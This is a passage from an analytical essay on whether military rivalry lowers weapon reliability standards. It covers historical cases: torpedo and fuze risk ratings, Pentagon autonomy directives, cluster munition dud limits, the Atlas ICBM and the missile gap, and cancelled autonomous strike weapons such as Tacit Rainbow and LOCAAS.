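|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
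| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The rating determines how senior the official who accepts the risk must be. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but the service's top acquisition official must accept a high one. No rating in the table rules out fielding a weapon, so a military in a hurry can still field one with a high risk if that official agrees.

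Each programme sets its own requirement for mission success, often between 80% and 95% for a guided weapon. These requirements are much looser than the fuze limit because a missile that misses usually wastes money and an opportunity, while a warhead that goes off in the magazine kills the crew.

Suppose a navy requires a new torpedo to sink or damage its target in 90% of well-aimed shots. In trials the torpedo succeeds 95% of the time, easily meeting the requirement, but once in 500 shots it circles back and hits the submarine that fired it. Under MIL-STD-882E, a one-in-500 chance of killing the crew is a high risk because its severity is "catastrophic" and its probability is "occasional". If the navy fired 10,000 of these torpedoes, it would expect to lose 20 submarines.

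The engineers then add a device that disables the warhead if the torpedo turns too far. Strikes on the submarine fall to one in two million shots, which counts as improbable under the standard. The device also disables 8% of the good torpedoes by mistake, so the success rate drops to 95% × 0.92, or about 87%. The torpedo is now much safer but fails the 90% requirement, so a navy that looked only at its hit rate would prefer the earlier version, which sinks 20 of its own boats.

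Scharre's earlier study, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), similarly separates the probability of a failure from its consequences, which depend on how much damage a system can do before a person can correct it. Tang's torpedo could do its damage only once, but an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones might keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and others with the same software might make the same mistake at the same time. Scharre calls this a risk of mass fratricide. A failure rate measured per shot can therefore understate the danger, because the failures may happen together.

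American weapons for joint use also need a safety review, which begins before a programme enters full-scale engineering development. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes this review and argues that forces in the field will not use an autonomous weapon they do not trust. The submarine crews of 1942 are a partial exception. They distrusted the Mark 14 but kept firing it because most of their boats had nothing better, although some captains disabled the part they trusted least.

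### What the Pentagon required of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. It called for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests. Blandy had made nearly the same demand in 1943, when he ordered that no torpedo device become standard until the Navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

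Other requirements made the duty to minimise unintended engagements more specific. A weapon had to finish its attack within the time its commander intended. If it could not, it had to stop or ask the operator for further instructions. After the software changed, testers had to check that the existing safety features still worked.

The Pentagon has also required senior review of most new autonomous weapons since 2012, when the reviewers were its heads of policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt, as were human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases, such as the Phalanx gun. The 2012 text already allowed a waiver for urgent military need, but the legal review could not be waived.

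The 2023 edition kept this structure and remains in force until the Pentagon completes the revision President Trump ordered in 2026. It added a requirement that weapons stay within the geographic area their commanders intended, as well as the time frame. It also required developers to follow the department's ethical principles for AI and created a working group to advise officials on the reviews. On paper, the requirements became slightly stricter during a decade in which American concern about China's military grew. That is weak evidence against the prediction that rivalry lowers standards, because the waiver allows haste and outsiders can see few of the decisions. Neither edition specifies how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

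### Cluster munitions and the 1% limit

The Pentagon did set a numerical limit on duds for cluster munitions, and later it had to decide what to do when it could not meet that limit. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets over an area. A bomblet that does not explode, called a dud, is a mission failure on the day of the attack. It can also become an unintended engagement years later, if a farmer or a child picks it up. A limit on duds therefore serves both the soldiers who fire the weapon and the civilians who return to the field.

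In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Many other governments agreed that year to ban the weapons altogether, but the United States did not join them. American forces were then fighting mainly insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, so commanders may have felt they were giving up little.

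The Pentagon did not field enough replacements in time. In November 2017, a year before the limit was due to take effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped the deadline. Commanders could keep the older munitions and approve their use to meet immediate needs in war until enough better ones were available. The Pentagon argued that the weapons were useful against massed enemy forces, and that giving up the best available weapons would risk mission failure and could lead to more military and civilian casualties. New purchases still had to meet the 1% limit or have features that made duds less dangerous, such as self-deactivation.

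In July 2023 President Joe Biden approved the transfer of cluster shells to Ukraine. Congress had restricted exports of cluster munitions with dud rates above 1%, so he used his authority to waive the restriction. Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells, and American factories could not yet make enough. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the shells the United States would send had a dud rate of no more than 2.35%, and that Russia was already firing cluster munitions in Ukraine with dud rates of 30% to 40%.

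The American figure came from tests, and duds in the field are often more common, for example when bomblets land in mud or soft soil. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has noted that specialists who clear old battlefields often report failure rates of 10% to 30%. One common type of American cluster shell holds 72 bomblets, so 1,000 of them scatter 72,000. The number left unexploded depends heavily on whose rate is right:

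| Dud rate | Unexploded bomblets from 1,000 shells |
|---|---|
| 1%, the 2008 limit | 720 |
| 2.35%, the Pentagon's figure for the shells sent in 2023 | 1,692 |
| 10%, the low end of clearance specialists' reports | 7,200 |
| 30%, the high end | 21,600 |

This is the clearest case so far in which a military knew that a weapon fell short of its own written standard and relaxed the standard because of the enemy it expected to fight. Civilians living near the targets, the people most exposed to duds, had no say in the 2017 decision. The case fits the argument that competition lowers standards, but the bomblets are not autonomous, and the Pentagon was keeping an old weapon rather than rushing out a new one.

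It is harder to say whether the shells sent in 2023 were insufficiently reliable, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Ukraine's government asked for the shells, and the duds would fall on its own territory. It promised not to fire the shells into cities, to record where it used them and to clear the ground after the war. Ukrainian officials judged that losing more land to Russia would be worse than the duds for the people living there. Critics replied that the duds would remain dangerous long after the shortage of ordinary shells ended.

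## The missile gap and the first intercontinental missiles, 1957 to 1965

In May 1961, Air Force generals told Congress that they expected their nuclear missiles to fail about half the time. Lieutenant General Mark Bradley, who was responsible for Air Force equipment, said that 50% was "about right" for missiles on the launch pad, according to the House hearing record *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961). By comparison, the cluster shells that the Pentagon defended in 2023 had bomblets that failed about 2% of the time in its tests.

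Bradley was talking about early long-range missiles such as the Atlas D, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union in about half an hour. The Air Force hurried it into service when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building ICBMs, a supposed lead that politicians called the missile gap. American officials learned in 1961 that the lead did not exist, so this period is an example of how a wrong estimate of a rival can affect decisions about an unfinished weapon.

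### Forecasts of the Soviet force

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably carry a warhead to America. In November a panel of outside advisers, the Gaither committee, warned President Dwight Eisenhower in a secret report that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It urged him to build many more missiles, and its conclusions leaked to the press.

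The intelligence agencies were also alarmed. In December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The agencies thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. They had seen only four launches of rockets this large, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief thought the other two were also mainly satellite tests, and that flight tests of a specific ICBM had not yet begun.

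In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history. That August a panel of missile experts counted 25 Soviet tests where it had expected 30 to 40, and decided that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. The agencies stopped describing it as a crash programme, but the forecast they approved in February 1960 was still much too high:

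| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The American analysts' main mistake was about the first Soviet ICBM, which they called the SS-6. The Soviets kept testing it, so the analysts assumed they would deploy it widely. The rocket was reliable, but its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

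Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that a Soviet force of about 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and analysts could find no sign of them. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could not confirm a single operational one outside the test range. But American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so anyone who expected a big force could argue that the missiles were in those areas. The flights stopped after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

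Two new sources settled the matter. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the West, told his handlers that Khrushchev's great missile force was practically nonexistent. That September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Their forecasts for mid-1963 had fallen too:

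| When they made the forecast | CIA or joint forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 |

The actual number was 91. The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, kept its forecast high to the end. In September 1961 it justified this partly by arguing that aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. Penkovsky's account suggests instead that Khrushchev was talking loudly because he had so few missiles.

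In the decision model with invented numbers, haste is worthwhile only when the rival is likely to field its system first. American planners had reason to think this likely in 1958 and much less reason by late 1961, although the Soviet force had hardly changed. In fact, the Atlas D went on alert in 1959, and the CIA later counted no operational Soviet launchers for January 1960.

The Soviet Union eventually built the large missile force that American analysts had forecast for mid-1961, but about three years late. According to State Department records, analysts estimated that it would have 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. Later estimates of Russian and Chinese military autonomy are harder to correct, because satellites can photograph launch pads but not software.

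### Atlas D on alert

The first Atlas D flew on 14 April 1959 and exploded. The next two, in May and June, also exploded within three minutes of launch. Flights on 28 July and 11 August succeeded. On 1 September the Air Force accepted the missile, and about a week later General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, declared it operational. An Air Force unit history, the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, attributes the hurry to pressure from the apparent missile gap.

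Two successes in five flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The engineers were changing the missile between flights, so the last two results were probably better evidence of its reliability than the first three. On 9 September a Strategic Air Command squadron in California launched an Atlas D that landed within a mile of its target near Wake Island, more than 5,000 miles away. Before the end of the year the Air Force had three Atlas Ds with nuclear warheads on alert, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*.

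By May 1961 the Air Force had launched 231 ballistic missiles of all types in tests and as space boosters. Of these, 159 (69%) succeeded completely, 34 succeeded partly and 38 failed. Bradley guessed that the missiles on alert would be 50% reliable. When a congressman asked why they should do worse than the earlier launches, Bradley answered that engineers who had worked on the missiles from the start had run the test launches. On the pads, factory-built missiles, new ground equipment and ordinary crews all had to work together for the first time.

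Major General Thomas Gerrity, who ran the missile programmes, used a chart to explain the reliability problem. A missile works only if all its main parts work, so its chance of working is the product of theirs. Ten parts that each work 99% of the time make a missile that works about 90% of the time, which was the Air Force's goal. Reliability drops each time engineers move to a harder stage, from single parts to a whole missile on a test stand, then to flight, then to a military base, and it climbs again as they find the new faults.

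Some missiles were also under repair at any given time. Of 27 Atlas missiles on operational pads, 22 were ready to fire, and if half of those worked, about 11 would have reached their targets.

The ground crews were a large part of the problem. Convair, which built the Atlas, had trained the Air Force crews and helped them run the missiles. The crews were supposed to take over in September 1960, and the first five launches they directed all failed. The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down* describes an investigation that concluded the Air Force was nowhere near ready to run the Atlas alone. If each launch had a 50% chance of success, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so the true chance of success was probably lower than 50% in the autumn of 1960, a year after Power had declared the missile operational.

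The Air Force responded with Golden Ram, a programme that ran from November 1960 to August 1961 and gave crews clearer technical documents and procedures and intensive training. General Bernard Schriever, who had led the development of the missiles, would not end it until there had been five successful launches in a row, the last two by Air Force crews without Convair's help. This was a meaningful but not very demanding test, since a missile that works 70% of the time passes it on about one try in six. Over its whole life, including its use as a space rocket, the Atlas D failed in 27 of 77 launches, according to the reference page *Atlas D*.

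The Air Force knew that the Atlas was unreliable when it put the missile on alert, but it is less clear that it lowered a standard to do so. Several years earlier, a general had told Congress to expect about 50% reliability, and Gerrity said that a programme would go ahead as long as its reliability was roughly 70% in the early stages. The Air Force always planned to field the missiles first and treated the 90% figure as a goal for later.

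### Several missiles for each target

That plan made some sense because a planner can aim several missiles at the same target. If each missile works with probability p and failures are independent, all n missiles fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that one missile works | Two missiles | Three missiles | Four missiles | Missiles needed for at least 90% |
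|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, about right for Atlas in May 1961 if missiles under repair count as failures | 64% | 78% | 87% | 5 |
| 50%, Bradley's figure | 75% | 88% | 94% | 4 |
| 70%, roughly the test record | 91% | 97% | 99% | 2 |
| 90%, the goal | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 1 |

To be 90% sure of hitting each of 100 targets, the Air Force would need 400 missiles that work half the time or 100 that work nine times in ten. It could therefore make up for low reliability by spending more on missiles. Gerrity said that the Air Force had picked 90% by weighing cost against effectiveness, because getting much closer to perfection would have been too expensive. Deterrence makes low reliability even easier to accept, because a Soviet leader considering an attack would not have found much comfort in a 50% chance that the missile aimed at Moscow would fail.

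The formula also gave the Air Force an argument for buying more missiles. A congressman asked whether the Air Force was ordering twice as many as it would need if they all worked. Major General Bruce Holloway replied that the requests allowed for the expected reliability and for missiles under repair. He also said the Air Force wanted 800 of its next missile, the Minuteman, instead of the 600 the government had approved.

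American analysts did the same calculation for the other side. CIA (1960) noted that Soviet planners would need fewer missiles if they expected better performance from them, but would probably make conservative assumptions. Such caution can feed an arms race, because when each side doubts its own missiles and orders extra ones, the other sees only a larger force pointed at it.

The formula fails when the missiles share a fault. If there is a 25% chance that a hidden flaw has ruined every warhead of a certain type, the chance of destroying the target cannot exceed 75%, however many of those warheads the planner uses.

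Historians report a fault in the W47, the warhead of the Navy's Polaris submarine missile. A mechanical safety device meant to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion could stick and keep the warhead from exploding when it should. The fault was like the one in the torpedo safety device that sometimes kept the Mark 6 from exploding. In May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris with a live warhead, and it worked. One success cannot rule out a common fault, because a single test would succeed a quarter of the time even if three warheads in four were bad. Some later writers think a large share of the fleet's warheads would have failed in the mid-1960s, but their estimates are not evidence of what the Navy believed when it sent the submarines on patrol.

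### Accidents in a hurry

Extra missiles make up for duds, but each one also adds to the risk of an accident. If each missile has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of a serious accident (an invented figure), one missile is very safe, but a thousand missiles kept for ten years have about a 10% chance of at least one serious accident.

The Soviet Union had the worst accident of the period. The R-16, which the Americans called the SS-7, was the smaller missile that Soviet leaders had been waiting for. Its fuel could stay in the tanks, so it could be fired at short notice. On 24 October 1960 the first one exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam, the main test range. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. According to Parkinson and Potter, CIA analysts noticed many flights into Tyuratam and then no launches for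 three months, and spies later reported that hundreds of people had been killed or injured.

According to accounts published in Russia decades later, the missile developed faults after technicians had fuelled it. Draining it would have meant a long delay, and Nedelin wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. He had technicians repair it on the pad without draining it, and sat nearby to hurry them. A mistimed electrical command then started the second-stage engine, and its flame burned through the fuel tanks below.

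The Soviet Union wanted the R-16 badly because of its rivalry with the United States, which almost none of its missiles could reach, despite Khrushchev's claims. But the November deadline came from a desire to please political leaders at home, not from the rivalry. A funding deadline similarly hurried the V-22 Osprey.

The accident did not change the general approach. The Soviets had begun building a launch complex for the new missile at Yur'ya, north-east of Moscow, in the autumn of 1959, a year before they first tried to launch one. When flight tests of the new types resumed in 1961, about half of the first 26 launches succeeded, including six of the last seven. The Americans had also finished the first operational Atlas launch site months before the Atlas D first flew successfully.

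The Air Force activated its first Minuteman missiles, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, during the Cuban missile crisis. Generals had told Congress in 1961 that the first ten would be ready in October 1962, so the crisis did not create the schedule, but it did affect how the crews followed the safety rules. Connor reported in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* that the political scientist Scott Sagan had found evidence that officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation from Washington.

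Launching a missile normally required crews in two separate underground centres to act together, but only one centre was ready. The second crew works like the second safety feature in a fuze. If, to use invented figures, one crew has a one-in-10,000 chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, the chance that two independent crews both do so is one in 100 million. Removing the second crew made the missiles available sooner but, on these figures, made an unauthorised launch 10,000 times more likely.

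The United States gained very little in return for the risk of an unauthorised launch. It already had many more bombers and missiles that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had aimed at it. If each missile works half the time, adding a fifth to four raises the chance of at least one hit from 94% to 97%. An unauthorised launch could have started the war the missiles were meant to prevent, and spare missiles would not have protected against that.

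During the crisis the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine missiles at Vandenberg, the Atlas base in California. It then test-launched another Atlas as previously scheduled, according to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, as retold by Arms Control Wonk (2010). If Soviet officials had known about the warheads, they could have mistaken the test for an attack. The test does not seem to have been a response to the crisis. People were following the old schedule without thinking about how a launch would look that week.

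The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that accidents with nuclear weapons become dangerous when equipment fails and people under time pressure then remove other safeguards. Equipment failures are common, but they usually remove only one or two of several safeguards.

### How much was due to rivalry

Rivalry clearly sped up the American programme. In November 1956, before Sputnik, the Air Force cut four Atlas squadrons from its plans and stretched out the schedule. It now planned to have four squadrons of the Atlas and four of the Titan, a second, larger ICBM, by March 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. In early 1958, a few months after Sputnik, the government accelerated the schedule, and by 1961 it planned 13 Atlas and 12 Titan squadrons. The Air Force would have fielded the Atlas anyway, but probably later and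 in smaller numbers.

Rivalry does not explain everything, because the Minuteman programme kept growing after the missile gap had disappeared. The government had approved 600 missiles when it still thought the Soviets might have dozens of ICBMs or more, and it eventually deployed 1,000. Soviet numbers were rising by then, so some increase was reasonable, but the services and their supporters in Congress also had their own reasons to want more.

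The forecasts followed the interests of the services that made them. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from an ICBM race, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter describe the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate as serving the short-term interests of the services. The Army and Navy turned out to be nearly right, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, so their accuracy may have been partly luck.

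Opinions about reliability also depended on interests. In the early 1950s, when bomber pilots ran the Air Force, some of its planners questioned whether ICBMs would be reliable enough to be worth developing. At the 1961 hearing, Representative George Mahon pointed out that new doubts about the missiles were tied to the argument for keeping bombers. The doubts may have been right anyway, since Bradley agreed that aircraft were still more reliable, but people who argue for reliability are not always those whose lives depend on the weapon.

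Domestic politics added to the pressure. In January 1960, at a hearing held by Senator Lyndon Johnson, senators asked Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, why the agency had lowered its forecasts. Johnson, Stuart Symington and John Kennedy had all criticised Eisenhower over missiles, and all three wanted the Democratic nomination for president that year. An official who gave a low estimate and turned out to be wrong would have faced much more blame than one who gave a high estimate.

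The Air Force also had a good technical reason to field missiles early. Golden Ram fixed faults in training and procedures that the test engineers had missed because they were not the people who would run the missiles. Gerrity told Congress that earlier missiles had become more reliable through operational experience. But the Air Force could have had ordinary crews practise launches before it declared the Atlas operational, and the first five failures would then have come before the missile went on alert. The need to learn from operational use justifies giving crews the missiles early, but it does not justify relying on the missiles.

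The Soviet decision about the SS-6 is a problem for a simple version of the race argument. The Soviet Union was behind and the missile was reliable, yet the Soviets deployed only a handful and waited for a better one. The SS-6 was too cumbersome to be worth building in large numbers, and Khrushchev could get some of the benefit of a large force by pretending to have one.

Soldiers' demand for weapons that work had less effect on the Atlas than on the Mark 14 torpedo, whose faults showed up in battle. Nobody ever fired an Atlas at an enemy, so its crews could learn only from practice launches, and a missile that failed to launch endangered nobody in peacetime. The Air Force retired the Atlas between May 1964 and March 1965. By then it had the solid-fuel Minuteman, which had no valves and pipes that could fail.

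## Autonomous strike weapons cancelled or withdrawn, 1980 to 2010

The Atlas often failed to launch, but its crews always knew where its target was, because cities and air bases do not move. By the 1980s American forces were also working on weapons for targets that move or hide, such as ships, mobile missile launchers and radars that switch off. The target might have moved before the weapon arrived, so the weapon had to search for it.

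Of four such weapons, the Pentagon never fielded three, and the Navy withdrew the fourth, an anti-ship missile, after about 12 years without firing it in combat. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, argues in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the American military has shown it will give up promising weapons it judges too risky. His reading supports the reliability argument, but auditors and historians often cite more ordinary reasons, including money and failed tests.

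### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. It carried a 1,000-pound warhead several hundred miles. The crew fired it towards an enemy ship's reported position, and near the end of its flight the missile searched the area with its own radar.

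No sensor on the launching ship could detect targets as far away as the anti-ship Tomahawk could fly. The Soviet navy used aircraft to spot targets and send corrections to its missiles in flight, but American submarine doctrine ruled this out. The US Navy instead gathered reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders and relayed them to the ship. According to *Tomahawk Part 2*, on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, this cut the delay in targeting information from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour.

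The missile flew at about 500 knots, so it needed half an hour to cover its effective range of 250 nautical miles. Even if the report was only an hour old at launch, a ship capable of 30 knots would have had an hour and a half to move and could be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of its reported position. The area of this circle grows with the square of the time since the report.

The table adds an invented shipping density of one other vessel per 1,000 square nautical miles, with the vessels scattered at random. The missile is assumed to attack the first ship it finds, which is equally likely to be any ship in the circle. If the circle holds N other ships on average, the chance of attacking the intended target is (1 − e^−N) ÷ N.

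| Age of the report at launch | Radius of the circle (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Other ships inside, on average | Chance of attacking the right ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 707 | 0.7 | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 2,827 | 2.8 | 33% |
| 1 hour | 45 | 6,362 | 6.4 | 16% |
| 3 hours | 105 | 34,636 | 35 | 3% |

If the Navy tracks the ship and knows its course and speed to within 5 knots, an hour-old report gives a circle with a radius of only 7.5 nautical miles, and the chance of attacking the right ship rises from 16% to 92%. When the missile was new, a contributor to The Submarine Review, a journal for submariners, also argued that crews should aim at where the target would be when the missile arrived, because a missile that had to search would lose surprise and be easier to shoot down.

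The missile also had a receiver that could pick out the radar signals of the intended kind of ship, but the receiver was useless if that ship kept its radar off. Naval Gazing describes a simulation from the 1980s, without naming its source, in which 139 missiles produced 17 hits on the intended target, 53 on other enemy ships and eight on neutral ships. The Navy wanted 90% to hit the intended target.

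If the simulation was realistic, about 6% of the missiles would have hit a neutral ship. Under MIL-STD-882E, a 6% chance of killing a neutral crew is a high risk. Firing more missiles, which made up for the unreliability of the Atlas, would have increased that risk. If each missile had a 12% chance of hitting its target, a commander would need 18 to be 90% sure of a hit, and he should expect them to hit about one neutral ship as well. The Naval Submarine League reported that the Soviets tended to fire anti-ship missiles in large salvoes and expected only a few hits, while the Americans planned to fire one or two.

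American officers worried about hitting the wrong ship. A contributor to The Submarine Review wrote that the political consequences of such a mistake were a reason not to let a submarine captain decide alone to fire at a target 200 miles away. However, he wanted a command on shore to control the missile and did not suggest giving it up.

The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1994, according to *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM* on the reference site Seaforces Online. The history published by the U.S. Naval Institute says the Navy did so because the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because the missile was slow enough for a fast ship to move a long way before it arrived. Naval Gazing adds that the Navy quickly discarded it once the Cold War ended and converted the missiles for land attack.

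The targeting problem is close to what people mean when they say that commanders could not control the weapon, so the later reading has some support here. But the Navy kept the missile throughout the 1980s despite this problem. It was also willing to fire missiles it could not recall. It launched 297 land-attack Tomahawks in the Gulf War of 1991, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1992) pointed out that these could not be recalled in flight or use a pilot's judgment. A land-attack missile that follows its instructions is unlikely to hit the wrong building, however, because buildings do not move.

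### Tacit Rainbow

The Air Force wanted Tacit Rainbow to attack air-defence radars. Ordinary anti-radar missiles follow a radar's signal to its source, so the radar's crew can defeat them by briefly switching it off. During the Vietnam War, American pilots flew close to enemy defences to get radar crews to switch their radars on. One unit lost all seven of its radar-hunting aircraft within six weeks of their arrival in 1966, according to The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow*.

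Tacit Rainbow was a missile meant to attack radars so that pilots would not have to. Once released by a bomber or fighter, it would fly to a chosen area, circle there for up to 80 minutes and dive on any radar whose signal matched its programmed list. If the radar switched off, the missile would go back to circling. Because the crew would choose the area and the types of radar but not a particular radar, it would count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's current definition.

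Northrop signed a contract in September 1981 to develop the Tacit Rainbow anti-radiation missile, with a target cost of $110.9 million and a deadline of July 1983. The first test launch came a year after the deadline. The Air Force learned in 1983 that the design did not meet its specification but carried on, and in 1986 it added $160.6 million and capped its share of development costs at $372.2 million. Northrop passed the cap in 1989, and the Navy left the programme the same year. These figures come from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991), which gives an estimated cost of about $4 billion for the whole programme up to 2000.

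The missile missed in more than half of 16 test flights, and only two of the last ten succeeded, according to a finding by GAO, the congressional audit office, quoted in The National Interest. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The Air Force still planned to commit to production before operational tests had shown that the missile worked, according to GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991). Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the programme in December 1990, and the cancellation became public in February 1991.

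There is almost no evidence that commanders refused Tacit Rainbow because they could not control it. The Inspector General blamed vague requirements, missing cost studies, poor quality control and the secrecy that had exempted the programme from normal review until 1986. The auditors reported no fear that the missile would attack the wrong targets. Navy scientists objected to the missile, but the complaints in the Los Angeles Times (1988) were about engineering, such as technical faults in the seeker and a body that turned badly.

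Cost and delay are not a complete explanation either, because most missile programmes ran over budget and schedule. GAO's *Tactical Missile Acquisitions* (1991) examined 12 missiles that had been in production for at least five years and found that all had exceeded their planned cost and schedule. The cost of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, rose from an estimated $3.4 billion to $13.1 billion and its schedule slipped by five years, but the Pentagon kept it. Tacit Rainbow had worse test results and a weaker justification, since it was mainly meant to help bombers and fighters get past Soviet defences and the Soviet threat was fading.

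GAO also noticed that officials often cited the threat to justify risky schedules. The Air Force had allowed less than four years to develop the AMRAAM, although similar missiles had taken up to ten. This partly supports the race argument, because rivalry did produce unrealistic schedules. But GAO thought such schedules often raised costs and delayed deployment. The Pentagon did not field Tacit Rainbow.

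The Air Force had accepted the Atlas D despite its early failures, when it had no other missile that could reach the Soviet Union. In 1990 it had an ordinary anti-radar missile in service, so it lost much less by giving up Tacit Rainbow.

### BAT and LOCAAS

BAT, short for Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology, was an unpowered bomblet for attacking columns of tanks far behind the front. An Army missile would carry six of them up to 190 miles and release them over the column. Each would detect engine noise and heat and steer itself into a vehicle. It had to search an area several miles wide because tanks travelling at 20 miles an hour could move five miles in the 15 minutes that planning and flight might take.

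The Army gave up the plan in the early 2000s and never fielded the version of the missile that would have carried BAT. BAT had been meant for Soviet tank armies that no longer existed, and CNAS does not list it among weapons that leaders rejected as too risky. Under the Pentagon's rules it was only semi-autonomous, because a person would have chosen the column to attack. Northrop Grumman later adapted it into a glide bomb called Viper Strike, which followed a laser spot that a person placed on the target. The change gave people more control, but it also suited wars against insurgents, who had no tank columns.

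American forces did field a similar weapon, the CBU-105, in 1999 and used it in Iraq in 2003. The bomb scatters 40 small warheads, each able to pick out and attack an armoured vehicle on its own. They cover at most about 15 acres, so a pilot who has seen a tank column can be fairly sure that most of the vehicles in that area belong to it.

In the Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from trucks and drove off before American aircraft could find them. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small powered munition meant to fly up to 70 miles, search about 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. Its search area was about 2,600 times that of the CBU-105.

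The chance of a mistake grows with the area searched. Suppose the software mistakes a harmless vehicle for a launcher once in every 100 square miles, on average. A 15-acre search would produce a false target about once in 4,000 attempts, but a full search of 62 square miles that found no real launcher would produce at least one false target about 46% of the time. If the software made a tenth as many of these mistakes, the figure would still be about 6%.

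The programme ended in the mid-2000s without fielding the munition. According to CNAS, the munition had passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the weapon searched for longer or over a wider area. A data link would have let a person check each target, but it would have made a cheap weapon more expensive and given the enemy something new to attack.

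LOCAAS is the clearest case in which the Pentagon may have refused a working weapon because people could not control it well enough. However, the account was written about 15 years later by a former official who was arguing that the Pentagon can be trusted with autonomous weapons. It explains the decision partly by quoting the 2012 directive on autonomy, which was issued years after the programme ended. The paper notes that weapon designers were still asking in 2009 how much autonomy the Pentagon allowed, so no rule on this existed when officials dropped LOCAAS. Officials may well have worried about human control before anyone wrote a rule about it. The cost of the data link also mattered, but it is hard to tell how much.

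The CNAS account also differs from the popular version. It attributes the refusal to leaders in Washington, while the reliability argument relies mainly on resistance from the people whose lives depend on the weapon. Launching LOCAAS from far away would have reduced the danger to pilots. The people most at risk from its mistakes were other soldiers and civilians near the launchers. If the account is right, Pentagon leaders gave weight to harm to people other than the weapon's users, which makes waiting more attractive in the decision model.

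### Harpy and Brimstone

The Israeli company IAI succeeded with an idea very like Tacit Rainbow. Its Harpy is a small drone that takes off from a truck-mounted launcher, circles over an area and dives on radars it detects. Israel fielded it and sold it to several countries, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey. In the mid-2000s the United States objected to Israeli work on the Chinese drones, but its concern was that Israel was strengthening China's forces.

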